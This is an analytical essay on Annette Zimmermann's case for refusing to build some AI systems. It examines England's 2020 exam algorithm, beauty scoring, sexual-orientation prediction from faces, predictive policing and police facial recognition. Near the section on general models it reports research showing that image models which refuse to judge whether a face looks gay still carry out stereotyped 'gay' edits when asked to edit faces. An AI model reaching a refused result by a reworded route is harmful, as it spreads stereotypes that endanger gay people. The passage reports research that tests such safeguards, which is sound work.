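# Annette Zimmermann's argument that some AI systems should not be built

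## The 2021 essay and the assumption it attacks

The political philosopher Annette Zimmermann published the essay "Stop Building Bad AI" in the spring of 2021 in Boston Review, an American magazine of politics and ideas. Zimmermann argues that people should not build certain AI systems. Much work on the ethics of AI starts from a system that already exists, or soon will, and looks for ways to make it fairer or more accurate. Zimmermann first asks whether anyone should have the system at all and what it would be for.

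Zimmermann teaches philosophy at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and leads a research group there on uncertainty and AI. The digital society conference re:publica, which listed Zimmermann as a 2026 speaker, gives their interests as political philosophy of AI, democratic theory, philosophy of science and social epistemology, which studies how people come to know things together.

The magazine's issue, "Redesigning AI", opened with a forum led by the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to Boston Review's editors, Acemoglu held that AI seriously threatens work and democracy, but that government policy, different professional norms and democratic oversight could still turn it toward shared prosperity. The economists, computer scientists and labor activists who replied debated how much new technology adds to inequality, how workers could get a say, and how people already burdened by biased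 systems could take part in research and design. Most of that debate was about redirecting AI. Zimmermann's essay, which was not part of the forum, argued more bluntly that some AI systems should not be built.

### Release now, repair later

The editors describe Zimmermann's target as the belief that a company can release a badly designed product and fix it later. They liken this to Facebook's motto "move fast and break things", adopted by a whole industry. Zimmermann expands on the essay in a later conversation with Matt Lord, an editor at the magazine. That conversation, *The algorithmic is political* (Zimmermann and Lord, 2024), challenges the broader assumption that everyone in society will eventually benefit if AI tools stay in use and engineers keep gradually improving them.

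That assumption depends on several others. Someone must be willing to make the repairs, and the editors report that Zimmermann doubts companies will police themselves. The harm done in the meantime must be tolerable, and the faults must be ones that engineering can fix. The repaired system must also be worth having, and this is the condition that interests Zimmermann most. The essay's subtitle in Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* is a call to think "not just about profit or performance, but above all about purpose."

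In the Princeton Engineering podcast interview *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused* (November 2021), Zimmermann grants that many people in the tech industry believe, "for good reason", that we should try to build or improve something useful whenever we can. To people who think this way, leaving a tool unbuilt looks like giving up.

Zimmermann had already raised the idea in 2020, in another Boston Review essay, *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, written with Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim, then doctoral students at Princeton. The essay focuses on the narrow systems already at work in courts, hiring, credit, schools and welfare offices rather than on fears about far-off superhuman machines. It warns against "learned helplessness", a term from psychology for giving up because one believes that nothing one does will matter. In this case, people give up because they believe AI development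 is inevitable. The essay insists that developing and deploying a system are choices, and that some systems perhaps should not go into use "no matter how much we can optimize them."

The essay proposes a democratic remedy. People need to be able to hold someone to account after a system has done harm, but the essay argues that a different discussion, open to society as a whole, has to come first. Downes quotes the question for that discussion in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*: "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?" The essay won a bioethics institute's award for early-career writers, and The Hastings Center's *Award-Winning Essay* quotes its line that responsibility "cannot simply be offloaded and outsourced to tech developers and private corporations."

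The 2020 essay already raises the possibility that some systems are beyond repair ("there may be some"), though mainly in relation to deployment. The 2021 essay makes this idea central and applies it earlier, at the design stage. According to the editors, Zimmermann now calls for frameworks to determine which kinds of AI are too risky even to design. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, cites the 2021 essay for the claim that technologists can choose when not to build. It also raises the question of under what conditions someone should build a model, which any such framework would have to answer.

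### What the terms mean

Optimization means improving an existing or planned system, for instance by making it more accurate or by spreading its errors more evenly across groups. Debiasing is optimization that tries to remove unequal treatment of social groups from a system's data or outputs. In the Princeton interview, Zimmermann discusses an example of such treatment, an Amazon hiring tool that ranked applicants partly by how well they would fit the company's existing teams. Few women worked on those teams, so an applicant who mentioned captaining a women's soccer team lost points. Zimmermann blames bad design rather than malice, and thinks the designers needed a different idea of what a good applicant looks like. Redesigning the tool in this way would be a form of optimization, and it may be the right solution in this case.

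Non-building means deciding not to develop a system at all. Non-deployment means deciding not to use a system in a given setting, temporarily or permanently, whether or not anyone has built it. A city that bars its police from using facial recognition has chosen non-deployment, since the software is still on sale elsewhere.

Algorithmic injustice is injustice caused or worsened by the use of algorithms in decisions about people. Structural injustice is lasting unfair disadvantage that institutions and social practices produce together, without any single wrongdoer. The 2020 essay connects the two through predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur. Police have long patrolled Black, Indigenous and Latinx neighborhoods more heavily than others, so the records are skewed before any programmer uses them.

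### The exam algorithm of 2020

A case from England shows how hard it can be to choose between fixing a system and refusing to build it. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus, including A-levels, which students take at about 18 and which largely determine university admission. Ministers wanted each student to get the grade they would most likely have earned, and the national spread of grades to be similar to other years. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explained its solution in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

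Teachers sent in a predicted grade for every student in every subject, along with a ranking of the students within each grade. A statistical model then predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in a subject, based on the school's past results in that subject. It adjusted the prediction if that year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The teachers' ranking determined which students got which grades. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past entries as well, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical method predicts reliably for so few people.

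Ofqual did not use the teachers' grades everywhere, partly because they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, and Ofqual said its main aim was fairness between students whose teachers had judged differently.

Results came out on August 13. Zimmermann says in the interview that "about 40 percent" of grades went down, which matches the official figure. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers 718,276 A-level grades, of which the model lowered 39.1%, raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. About two-thirds of A-level students (184,406 of 274,566) had at least one grade lowered. Zimmermann also says that a student might go from an A to a fail, but this was rare if it happened at all. An A is five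 steps above a fail, and Research Professional News (2020) reports that 35.6% of grades fell by one step, 3.3% by two and only 0.2% by three or more.

Ofqual disputed even the word "downgraded". In *Looking ahead to A level results* (2020), posted three days before results day, it argued that a teacher's judgment had only ever been one part of the calculation, so adjusting it took nothing away from anyone. This argument has some merit, since overall results were still slightly higher than in 2019, but it was little comfort to a student who received a B after their teachers had predicted an A.

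Teenagers protested in the streets, in what Zimmermann believes was the first in-person protest against algorithmic injustice. On August 17, four days after results day, Ofqual gave in. Ofqual's *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020) records that every student would now receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. For 97.8% of A-level entries, that was the teachers' grade.

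Zimmermann says the algorithm treated poorer students worse, and names students of color and working-class students in particular. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students or those with legally protected characteristics. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's 2021 review of the models used in all four UK nations, reports that attainment gaps between groups did not widen. But those analyses tested whether the gaps had grown. A model that carries last year's inequality into this year would pass that test, and the regulator notes that schools' past grades contained known differences between groups. Ofqual's finding therefore counts against the charge that the algorithm added a new bias, but does not address the complaint about structural injustice.

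The results by type of school complicate things further. Here are Ofqual's figures for A-levels:

| Type of school | Grades the model lowered | A or above, 2019 | A or above, calculated 2020 | A or above, final 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academy (state) | 39.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Comprehensive or middle (state) | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
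| Sixth-form college | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

Private schools gained most from the algorithm at the top grades, and Ofqual attributes the uneven gains mainly to small classes. About 8% of private-school entries were in groups too small for the full adjustment, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. But refusing a system means using an alternative, which has its own injustices. The gap in top grades between private schools and comprehensives was 23.8 percentage points in 2019, 26.6 under the algorithm and 27.7 after its withdrawal, though the withdrawal narrowed the gap at grade C and above from about 15 points to 10.

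### Fix it or refuse it?

On the technical side, Zimmermann says the model lacked a good way to measure uncertainty. If a school had poor results until three years ago and then improved quickly, a prediction based on its mixed record deserves little confidence, but the model still produced one definite grade per student. Zimmermann says the algorithm would have been better if it had taken this uncertainty into account. It could have been repaired by flagging the uncertain predictions and then either giving the teachers' grades more weight in those cases, as Ofqual already did for small classes, or having a person look at each one. The statistics regulator found little human review of individual results before they were released.

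This is a case for optimization, even though Zimmermann wants people to consider refusal. When Ofqual tested its approach on 2019 data, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered that comparable to the ordinary inconsistency of exam marking. A one-grade error can still lose someone a university place, so better handling of uncertainty would have spared some students real harm.

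A more careful model would not have resolved the protesters' complaint, at least as Zimmermann reports it. They felt that the system had put them among "people who just never had a shot" because of how earlier students at their school had done. A more careful model would still have based their grades partly on other people's results, and they would still have had no exam in which to prove it wrong. It is less clear whether this objection is decisive, since nobody could sit an exam that summer.

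The case counts against the idea of repairing a system later, though, because repair requires a second attempt. The Office for Statistics Regulation points out that the method was new, with no earlier versions to learn from, and that universities and others were making decisions about young people's lives on the day the grades came out. By 2021 the education secretary had decided against using an algorithm: "This year, we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." The regulator worried that such reactions would deter public bodies from using helpful models, and in its *Securing public confidence in algorithms* its director general, Ed Humpherson, complains of a debate that swings between "blind optimism" and "complete rejection". But it also advises officials who commission models that a model may not be the best way to meet their need.

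### The argument in steps

Zimmermann's position falls between Humpherson's two extremes. Put together from the essay's stated thesis and the Princeton interview, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a system would be useful and people are able to build or improve it, there is a presumption in favor of doing so, meaning a default that holds until someone gives a good enough reason against it.
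2. Such reasons exist. They can come to light before design begins or after the system is in use.
3. The system's purpose can supply one. Software that scores faces for beauty may measure what it sets out to measure and still serve no end worth pursuing.
4. The setting can supply another. Where an institution is deeply unjust, a tool that makes it run more smoothly can spread the injustice, as Zimmermann fears of facial recognition in policing.
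5. Where optimization cannot remove the reason, people should not deploy the system, and if they can see the problem in advance they should not build it.

The first step concedes a lot, and some critics of AI would not accept it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI in the United States, quotes a critique of machine-learning models that predict individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them. The critique concludes that such models "should be considered presumptively illegitimate", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use one. England's exam algorithm made predictions of this kind. Under this stricter view, Ofqual would have had to justify having the algorithm at all, whereas Zimmermann's version requires someone to show why it should be scrapped.

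The second step allows for learning from a system in use. Zimmermann wants designers to ask about purpose from the start, but also to stay ready to change their minds once they see how a model interacts with the social world. A developer who releases a tool and then revises it is doing part of what Zimmermann recommends. Zimmermann objects to developers who will revise a tool but won't consider withdrawing it.

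The fifth step has a gap. In the interview, Zimmermann defends at length not deploying some tools, often temporarily, and they say that a more just society might be able to use tools that ours should not. If present conditions are the only problem, developers could build a tool now and wait to deploy it. The argument against building it needs a further premise, for example that finished software rarely goes unused.

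Calling the conclusion a duty not to build would be a reconstruction. In the interview, Zimmermann says that we "should" not deploy certain tools and "should" make exceptions to the presumption, but does not speak of a duty. The 2020 essay asks what "responsibilities and obligations" we bear, but for AI's social consequences in general. The subtitle of the 2021 essay mentions what justice demands, but only that we think about purpose. The difference matters because "should" can mean just that refusing is the wisest course, all things considered, while a duty is usually something a particular person owes to others, who can complain of having been wronged if that person builds the system anyway.

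## Systems whose purpose is the problem

Zimmermann's first reason not to build some AI systems applies even to systems that do what their designers want. In the Princeton Engineering interview, they describe AI tools that are fairly accurate but whose purpose is "badly defined". Making these tools more accurate would not fix that problem.

### Beauty scores and the freedom to opt out

Beauty-scoring apps take a photo of a face and return a number. Zimmermann describes them as measuring distances between facial features to assess the face's symmetry. According to the technology site Input, summarizing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the apps also assess skin texture, blemishes and bone structure, using neural networks trained on sample photos and people's judgments of those photos. An accurate score is therefore one that matches the judgments of those particular people. Face++,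 from the Chinese company Megvii, ranks women with darker skin and wider noses as less attractive. Input attributes this to training photos that mostly showed lighter skin and European features.

More varied photos and raters might correct that bias. Zimmermann would still ask why anyone needs an automated measure of beauty and how it "moves us further as a society". Even a score without racial bias would presuppose an objective standard of beauty, which Zimmermann thinks we have ethical and political reasons to question.

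This test is too strict on its own, because a pointless product has to do some harm before there is a case for refusing to build it. Many games and photo filters do nothing for society, and few people want to stop anyone from making them. The apps also have a purpose for their makers, since according to Input they then recommend creams and even surgery.

Zimmermann accepts that nobody has to get a beauty score, but replies that companies with this expertise also use it for worse things. Megvii worked with the telecoms company Huawei to test a "Uighur alarm", which would use facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China whom the government has detained in large numbers. The Washington Post and the surveillance research firm IPVM reported the test in December 2020, based on a Huawei document. Huawei replied that it was only a test and that nobody had used the alarm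 in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its systems to target ethnic groups.

Zimmermann's claim that the beauty tool "enabled" this collaboration overstates the link. Face++ is Megvii's general face-analysis service, and beauty scoring is one function among several, so Megvii could have tested the alarm without scoring anyone's looks. Both applications use software that turns a face into numbers, but so do phones that unlock by face recognition. If the chance of repurposing were enough to rule out a system, it would rule out nearly all face analysis. It makes more sense to weigh that risk against a system's benefits, although Zimmermann does not put it that way in the interview. A modest risk of misuse may justify giving up a product that does little good, but not one that finds missing children.

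Another, simpler answer to the point about choice is that opting out protects people only if they alone decide whether an app scores their face. Input notes that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was criticized in 2020 over a memo that called for suppressing videos of people deemed "ugly". A platform that automated such a policy would score everyone who posted.

### Amazon's Halo

Zimmermann's next example is Halo, a health wristband that Amazon launched in 2020. Users scanned their nearly naked bodies with it, and it monitored their speech through the day to infer their emotional state from their tone of voice. Zimmermann regards Amazon's word for this, "holistic", as a euphemism for collecting more data. They doubt that such crude measurements can capture emotions, and they see no clear benefit that would justify the intrusion. They also describe a test by two journalists, a man and a woman, in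 which the band labelled the man's voice assertive and the woman's opinionated. The anecdote is telling but weak evidence of bias, because the two may have spoken differently that day.

Halo's purpose is easier to defend than a beauty score's. Someone who often comes across as harsher than they mean to might welcome feedback on their tone. The better objections to Halo are that it invaded privacy and may not have worked. A redesign could in principle address at least the first. Amazon discontinued the band in 2023, citing a crowded market and an uncertain economy.

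### Sexual orientation from photographs

The most serious of these cases is a study that the Stanford researchers Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published in 2018 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They took 35,326 photos from public profiles on an American dating site, all of white people who identified as gay or straight. They used an existing neural network, trained to recognize the same person in different pictures, to turn each face into a list of numbers, and then trained a simpler model to predict sexual orientation from those numbers.

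To measure accuracy, they compared pairs of one gay and one straight person of the same sex and counted how often the model correctly identified which one was gay. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With one photo per person, the model was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photos, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges who saw single photos were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

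These percentages do not measure how well the model would perform in a crowd, where most people are straight. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, last updated in 2022, gives the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men whom the five-photo model ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. A random sample of 100 would include about seven gay men.

Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) report in *Physiognomy Revisited* that 66 countries criminalize same-sex activity. Suppose the police in one of them used the model. They would expose 47 gay men and put 53 straight men under suspicion. A more accurate model would put fewer straight men under suspicion and expose more gay men. This is the clearest case for Zimmermann's view that optimization can be beside the point, because here it would make the system better at serving a wrongful purpose.

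Zimmermann also says in the interview, incorrectly, that the Stanford tool predicted people's propensity for violent crime. The claim about criminality comes from a separate paper that two computer scientists from China posted online in 2016. According to Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, the two scientists reported nearly 90% accuracy in picking out "criminals" from government ID photos. The mix-up is understandable, since Kosinski said after the Stanford study that algorithms would soon read criminal inclinations from faces.

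### What the model was picking up

Wang and Kosinski thought that much of the signal came from face shape. They found that gay men's faces were slightly more feminine on average and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine. They linked this to a theory that hormone levels before birth influence sexual orientation.

Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked on machine learning at Google, and Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton, suspected that the model was mostly detecting how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about things like makeup, glasses and beards. In pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based on eyeshadow alone identified which was which 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, such as whether the woman had long hair or worked outdoors, raised accuracy to 70%, close to the Stanford model's 71% from one photo. They also argued that straight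 men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger.

Two researchers later repeated the experiment on new photos. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, used 20,910 pictures from dating sites, without restricting race or country, and got 68% for men and 77% for women. A model given only heavily blurred photos got 63% and 72%, so color and brightness carried much of the information. But Leuner found no correlation between sexual orientation and the angle of the head, which counts against the selfie explanation. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered all but a thin border of background in each picture and found that the border still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of each color.

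Kosinski and Wang cite both papers as successful replications. Both do replicate the finding that dating photos contain some information about sexual orientation, but neither shows that facial structure does. A thin strip of background doesn't show the face at all. Leuner leaves open how much of the information comes from the face and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

The original figures are also in doubt. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman passed on an anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared. When the reanalysts shuffled the data and reran the published procedure, every accuracy score fell below 57%. Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to protect people's anonymity, but Gelman thought the drop was too large for the noise to explain. He had not checked the reanalysis himself, and a mistake in the shuffling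 could also produce scores that close to chance. Leuner's result does not depend on the Stanford data, so it still supports the general finding even if the original percentages are wrong.

### Expressive harm

Zimmermann's objection does not depend on who is right about this. A practice does expressive harm when it wrongs people through what it communicates about them, apart from any other damage it causes. For example, a club that bars a minority wrongs the people in that minority in this way even if none of them wanted to join.

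The 19th-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognize criminals by their features, and Nazi officials later measured skulls and noses to sort people by race. Zimmermann argues that using a method that echoes this history entrenches the idea that some people "just look gay or look like they're criminals", and that this is bad even if the tool outperforms human judges. If anything, high accuracy makes the idea more convincing.

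The replications make this worse, though Zimmermann does not discuss them. A model may succeed because of glasses and lighting, but a headline about its success will suggest that sexual orientation shows in the face itself. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) make the related criticism that researchers in this area, in seeking precision, strip away the social context on which such signals depend.

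However, expressive harm is a stronger reason against using or advertising a face-reading tool than against writing the code, because a classifier's message depends on who uses it and how they present it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also predicted women's sexual orientation, from their use of eyeshadow, but few readers would take offense, because the researchers' aim was to debunk a stereotype.

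### Building a tool as a warning

Zimmermann asks why we need AI to determine whether people are gay. Kosinski and Wang answer that we don't, and that this was why they published. They deny having built a "privacy-invading tool". They used standard methods and widely available software, and wanted to warn gay people and lawmakers about what companies and governments could already do. They cite Kosinski's 2013 study, which showed that Facebook "Likes" reveal intimate traits, as a precedent. They write that Facebook stopped making Likes public by default within weeks of the study's publication.

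Zimmermann does not respond to this defense in the interview. The defense shows that a study can have a different purpose from the tool it tests, such as exposing a weakness. Todorov, whom Leuner quotes, sees a danger even in the demonstration, because talk of such tools may encourage repressive governments to try them whether or not they work. Leuner still thinks people need to know what their photos reveal, because automation allows surveillance on a scale that human guesswork could not.

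A warning also justifies only the work needed to give it. The first demonstration may have been worth the risk, but making the model more accurate would greatly increase the danger while adding little to the warning. The replications were worth doing because people learned something new from them about protecting themselves. Dawei Wang found that blurring or masking a photo does not reliably hide sexual orientation, and concluded that companies and governments should bear the burden of protecting privacy.

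Kosinski and Wang's account of their purpose is less consistent than the defense requires. In their note, they say the study is "not about sexual orientation or its origins", yet *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* quotes their original article as saying that the findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation." They also write in the note that modern science supports the main claim of physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from faces. Kosinski sounded more cautious in a 2021 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, saying "we're not really talking about faces here" but about images, which also reflect self-presentation and picture quality. A warning about photos could have left out the hormone theory, which would have made its message less harmful.

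### Wrong aims and impossible tasks

Other critics reject some of the same systems because the systems cannot work. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Maanas Kumar Sharma defines "impossible AI" as systems for tasks at which "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work", a phrase he takes from earlier research. Common examples include inferring emotions, criminality or sexual orientation from faces. A camera cannot detect criminality because it is not a real human trait, while sexual orientation is real but, on this view, does not correspond to any set of physical features.

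The face studies show why it matters to separate this argument from Zimmermann's. If the only reason to refuse such a tool is that it can't work, every model that beats chance weakens the case. A critic can answer that the models rely on features of the photos rather than the faces, and the evidence about blurring and backgrounds supports that. But a government hunting for gay men would not care which features the tool used. Zimmermann can object to the tool even if it works.

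Predictive optimization means making decisions based on predictions, as England's exam algorithm did. The case against it is closer to the claim of impossibility. It rests on structural flaws that such systems share, and a developer could in principle show that a particular model overcomes them. No test result could justify the Uighur alarm, because its purpose was to single out an ethnic group for the police.

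Some systems have a wrong purpose and also don't work. Sharma mentions Faception, an Israeli company that claims to tell from a photo whether someone is a terrorist and likens its method to "blood testing". It probably can't do this, and a tool that only seemed to work could do great damage at an airport. It is often easier to persuade a buyer that such a product doesn't work than that its purpose is wrong. But relying on that argument alone is risky, because someone may later produce better accuracy figures.

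### Models without a single purpose

The purpose test is easiest to apply to a system that does one thing. Many people now use general models that can write code, describe photos and edit pictures, and these models have no single purpose. Such a model can associate some facial features with beauty even if nobody set out to build a beauty scorer. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) examined which facial features four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, associate with words such as "attractive" and "criminal". For "attractive", East Asian features got the lowest or second-lowest value of ten features in every model, though the uncertainty was large.

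Developers can train a general model to refuse certain requests, which amounts to non-deployment for one purpose. Datta and colleagues show that such models may not refuse every time. They gave 150 computer-generated faces to two image models from 2025, one from Google and one from OpenAI, and asked whether each person was gay. Both models consistently refused. They refused more than 90% of the time when shown two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay.

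The researchers then asked the same models to edit 1,002 faces to look gay or straight, combined with one of four racial or ethnic identities. Google's model refused at most about 0.1% of requests. OpenAI's refused 17% to 30%, depending on the set of faces, and sometimes responded differently to the same request. The models had declined to say that gay people look a certain way, and the instructions ruled out flags and symbols, but a separate classifier could still tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time.

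Zimmermann's 2021 interview does not discuss general models. Their remark that the same method of inference can serve many purposes applies well to these models, but it also makes the argument against building them harder to state. Refusing to train a general model because it can stereotype faces would mean giving up everything else it does. Providers then have to consider purpose at deployment, when they decide which requests to allow, and so does anyone who builds a product on the model. An app that uses a general model to rate its users' faces has as definite a purpose as Face++'s beauty score, even if its developer wrote only a few lines of instructions.

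## Why a more accurate system can still be unjust

Zimmermann's second reason for refusal applies to systems with a defensible aim, such as helping police decide where to patrol or helping lenders judge who can repay. But in an unjust setting, making such a system more accurate may not help.

### Two districts

Suppose two districts, North and South, have 1,000 residents each, and 100 people in each commit a crime every year. Police patrol North more heavily, so they arrest 60 of its offenders but only 30 of South's. For simplicity, they never arrest an innocent person. An engineer trains a model on the arrest records to estimate how likely a resident of each district is to offend. The model predicts arrests perfectly, so it estimates the risk at 6% in North and 3% in South, although the true figure is 10% in both.

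More data of the same kind would not correct this. Ten years of records would contain 600 arrests in North and 300 in South, which would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong figures. Deleting race from the records would not help either, because the extra arrests in North would still be there. The criminologist Ugwudike calls the hope that deleting race would help the "bias elimination fallacy".

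An evaluation can include many variables and still omit important ones. *Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022) discusses a well-known evaluation of electronic monitoring that included 122 variables. According to a critic Barabas cites, none of them covered employment, access to housing or the strictness of the supervising officer, which many analysts and former prisoners consider the main influences on reoffending.

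The gap can also grow once police act on the scores. Suppose the department has 90 patrols, each of which catches one offender a year, and each year it moves ten patrols to the district with the higher score:

| Year | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Reported risk, North | Reported risk, South | True rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 7% | 2% | 10% |
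| 3 | 80 | 10 | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 90 | 0 | 9% | 0% | 10% |

In the arrest records, crime would appear to be rising in North and disappearing in South. This result depends on how the department uses the scores. If it divided its patrols in proportion to them, it would send 60 to North and 30 to South every year, and the original gap would last but not widen.

Chicago police used a real list that worked similarly, called the Strategic Subjects List. An article from the Social Science Research Council describes it as a "popularity ranking for policing" that, by design, sent officers toward people who already had more contact with the police.

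A survey asking residents about crimes they had suffered would help, because it would not depend on patrols and could show that the two districts are alike. But designers of criminal justice tools seldom look beyond official records. According to Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate* (2023), the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe finds that most large datasets behind pretrial algorithms come from sources such as police records and court documents. Designers may ask judges what they need from a tool, but are much less likely to ask people who have been locked up.

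Some faults of this kind are easier to repair. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, describe an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical spending accurately for both Black and white patients, but its designers had treated spending as a measure of need. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Its designers could have predicted illness instead, since hospitals keep diagnoses and test results, though these records also miss people who rarely see a doctor. The arrest example is a reason to distrust a particular measurement. It supports refusing to build a system only where no better measurement is available, or where police would misuse a correct one.

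### When people stop asking questions

Automation bias is people's tendency to question a decision less when it comes from a process that seems objective and data-driven. In the Princeton Engineering interview, Zimmermann argues that this makes algorithms doubly dangerous, because they can both enlarge a disparity and hide it. For example, a police chief who sent more patrols to North might not have to defend the choice if it were based on a score of 6% rather than a hunch.

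Research suggests that American judges don't always defer to risk scores. A researcher writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials in one state and found that judges routinely ignored the state's risk tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". Some officials did not know that their courts were supposed to use it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. Zimmermann's worry that numbers can hide injustice therefore applies even where automation bias is weak, because judges can use the scores to defend decisions they made themselves.

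### Treating like cases alike

The arrest model measures the wrong thing. In *Proceed with Caution* (2021), Zimmermann and the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach argue more ambitiously that under structural injustice, even a highly accurate system that measures the right thing can be procedurally unjust, meaning that the way it reaches decisions is unfair, regardless of the results.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach start from the old principle that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, and apply it to mortgage lending. A lender's model correctly predicts who will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she lacked affordable childcare. Another has the same credit risk but has not suffered comparable disadvantages. The model treats them identically because it compares only their risk. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the cases differ in a morally relevant way,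 so treating them identically violates the principle even though it seems to follow it.

In statistical terms, structural injustice is a hidden confounder, a cause that affects both what goes into a model and what it predicts. Past discrimination in lending affected both where people live and their ability to repay. A zip code therefore predicts default, and will continue to as long as the injustice lasts. Even a neighborhood's average temperature can carry this information, because areas where lenders once refused loans to Black residents now have more pavement and fewer trees.

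Hiding race from the model fails for this reason, and also makes it harder to find out how far race affects the results. More sophisticated methods still leave a moral choice open. One rule that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach discuss, from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires for any two people *x* and *y* that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, M gives each person's probabilities of the possible outcomes, and D measures how far apart those probabilities are. Similar people must therefore get similar chances. No formula can determine which *d* is right. If *d* depends only on credit risk, the two applicants are zero distance apart and must receive the same treatment. If it also depends on the reasons for their risk, the rule allows different treatment but doesn't require it.

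A lender could reply that ability to repay is the only similarity that matters for a loan, and that giving the single mother a mortgage she will default on wouldn't help her. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach have a partial answer. They want lenders to consider options besides approval or denial, such as a lower rate or social services. A lower rate would make repayment easier, but it would also make the lender pay for a childcare shortage it may not have caused. They hold that private companies have duties of justice too, because they help shape society, but they don't work out how much any one company should pay.

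They ask decision-makers to be cautious and avoid "doxastic negligence" (from the Greek for belief), which means deciding how someone deserves to be treated purely from an algorithm's output, without thinking about whether that output settles the matter. A loan officer should ask how much a refusal would hurt this applicant and whether their own biases are affecting their judgment. If the officer can't tell how far injustice has held the applicant back, they should suspend judgment and give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while gathering more information.

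Caution would slow decisions down, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept the delay. They think injustice on the scale automation makes possible matters far more than efficiency. They also argue that a cautious lender can still act, since it could approve more loans to disadvantaged groups and stay ready to revise its rules.

Caution is a much weaker demand than refusal, because a lender could be cautious and still keep its model. The paper mentions only in passing that changing laws, or rethinking the purpose of automation in an area, may often be better than an algorithmic fix. The case for refusal is stronger where people are unlikely to be cautious. An official with hundreds of cases and a score for each, for example, has little time to suspend judgment.

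### Police facial recognition

Police facial recognition compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) notes that such systems identified women and people of color less accurately than white men unless developers carefully corrected for biased training data. In its example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from Michigan, for stealing watches after a system wrongly matched him to blurry security footage. They held him for 30 hours before admitting the match was wrong. A cautious officer would have treated the match as a lead and looked for other evidence.

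San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned police use of facial recognition in 2019. Zimmermann says that San Francisco's ordinance explicitly cited the technology's unequal racial impact. She also says that companies including Amazon and IBM said in summer 2020 that they would stop deploying it in law enforcement until there was proper regulation. Zimmermann welcomed these steps but preferred industry-wide regulation, because she thinks citizens of a democracy should have equally secure rights wherever they live. By 2023, according to Prospect, more than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted police use, though some had reversed their decisions.

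Other companies wanted to improve the technology instead. Google concluded that the systems failed more often on dark-skinned faces because the training data contained too few of them. Zimmermann describes how a Google subcontractor tried to fill the gap by offering $5 gift cards to Black and homeless people in cities such as Los Angeles and Atlanta. Its workers presented the task as a "selfie game" or a survey and hurried people through it. They had instructions to say no if anyone asked whether the phone was recording their face.

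Zimmermann considers this both deceptive and exploitative. The people in the scans might eventually benefit from more accurate tools, and Zimmermann accepts that an exploitative deal can benefit both sides, but thinks this doesn't excuse the deception. The way the tools were improved was itself unjust, because it exploited the same groups that the faulty tools had already harmed.

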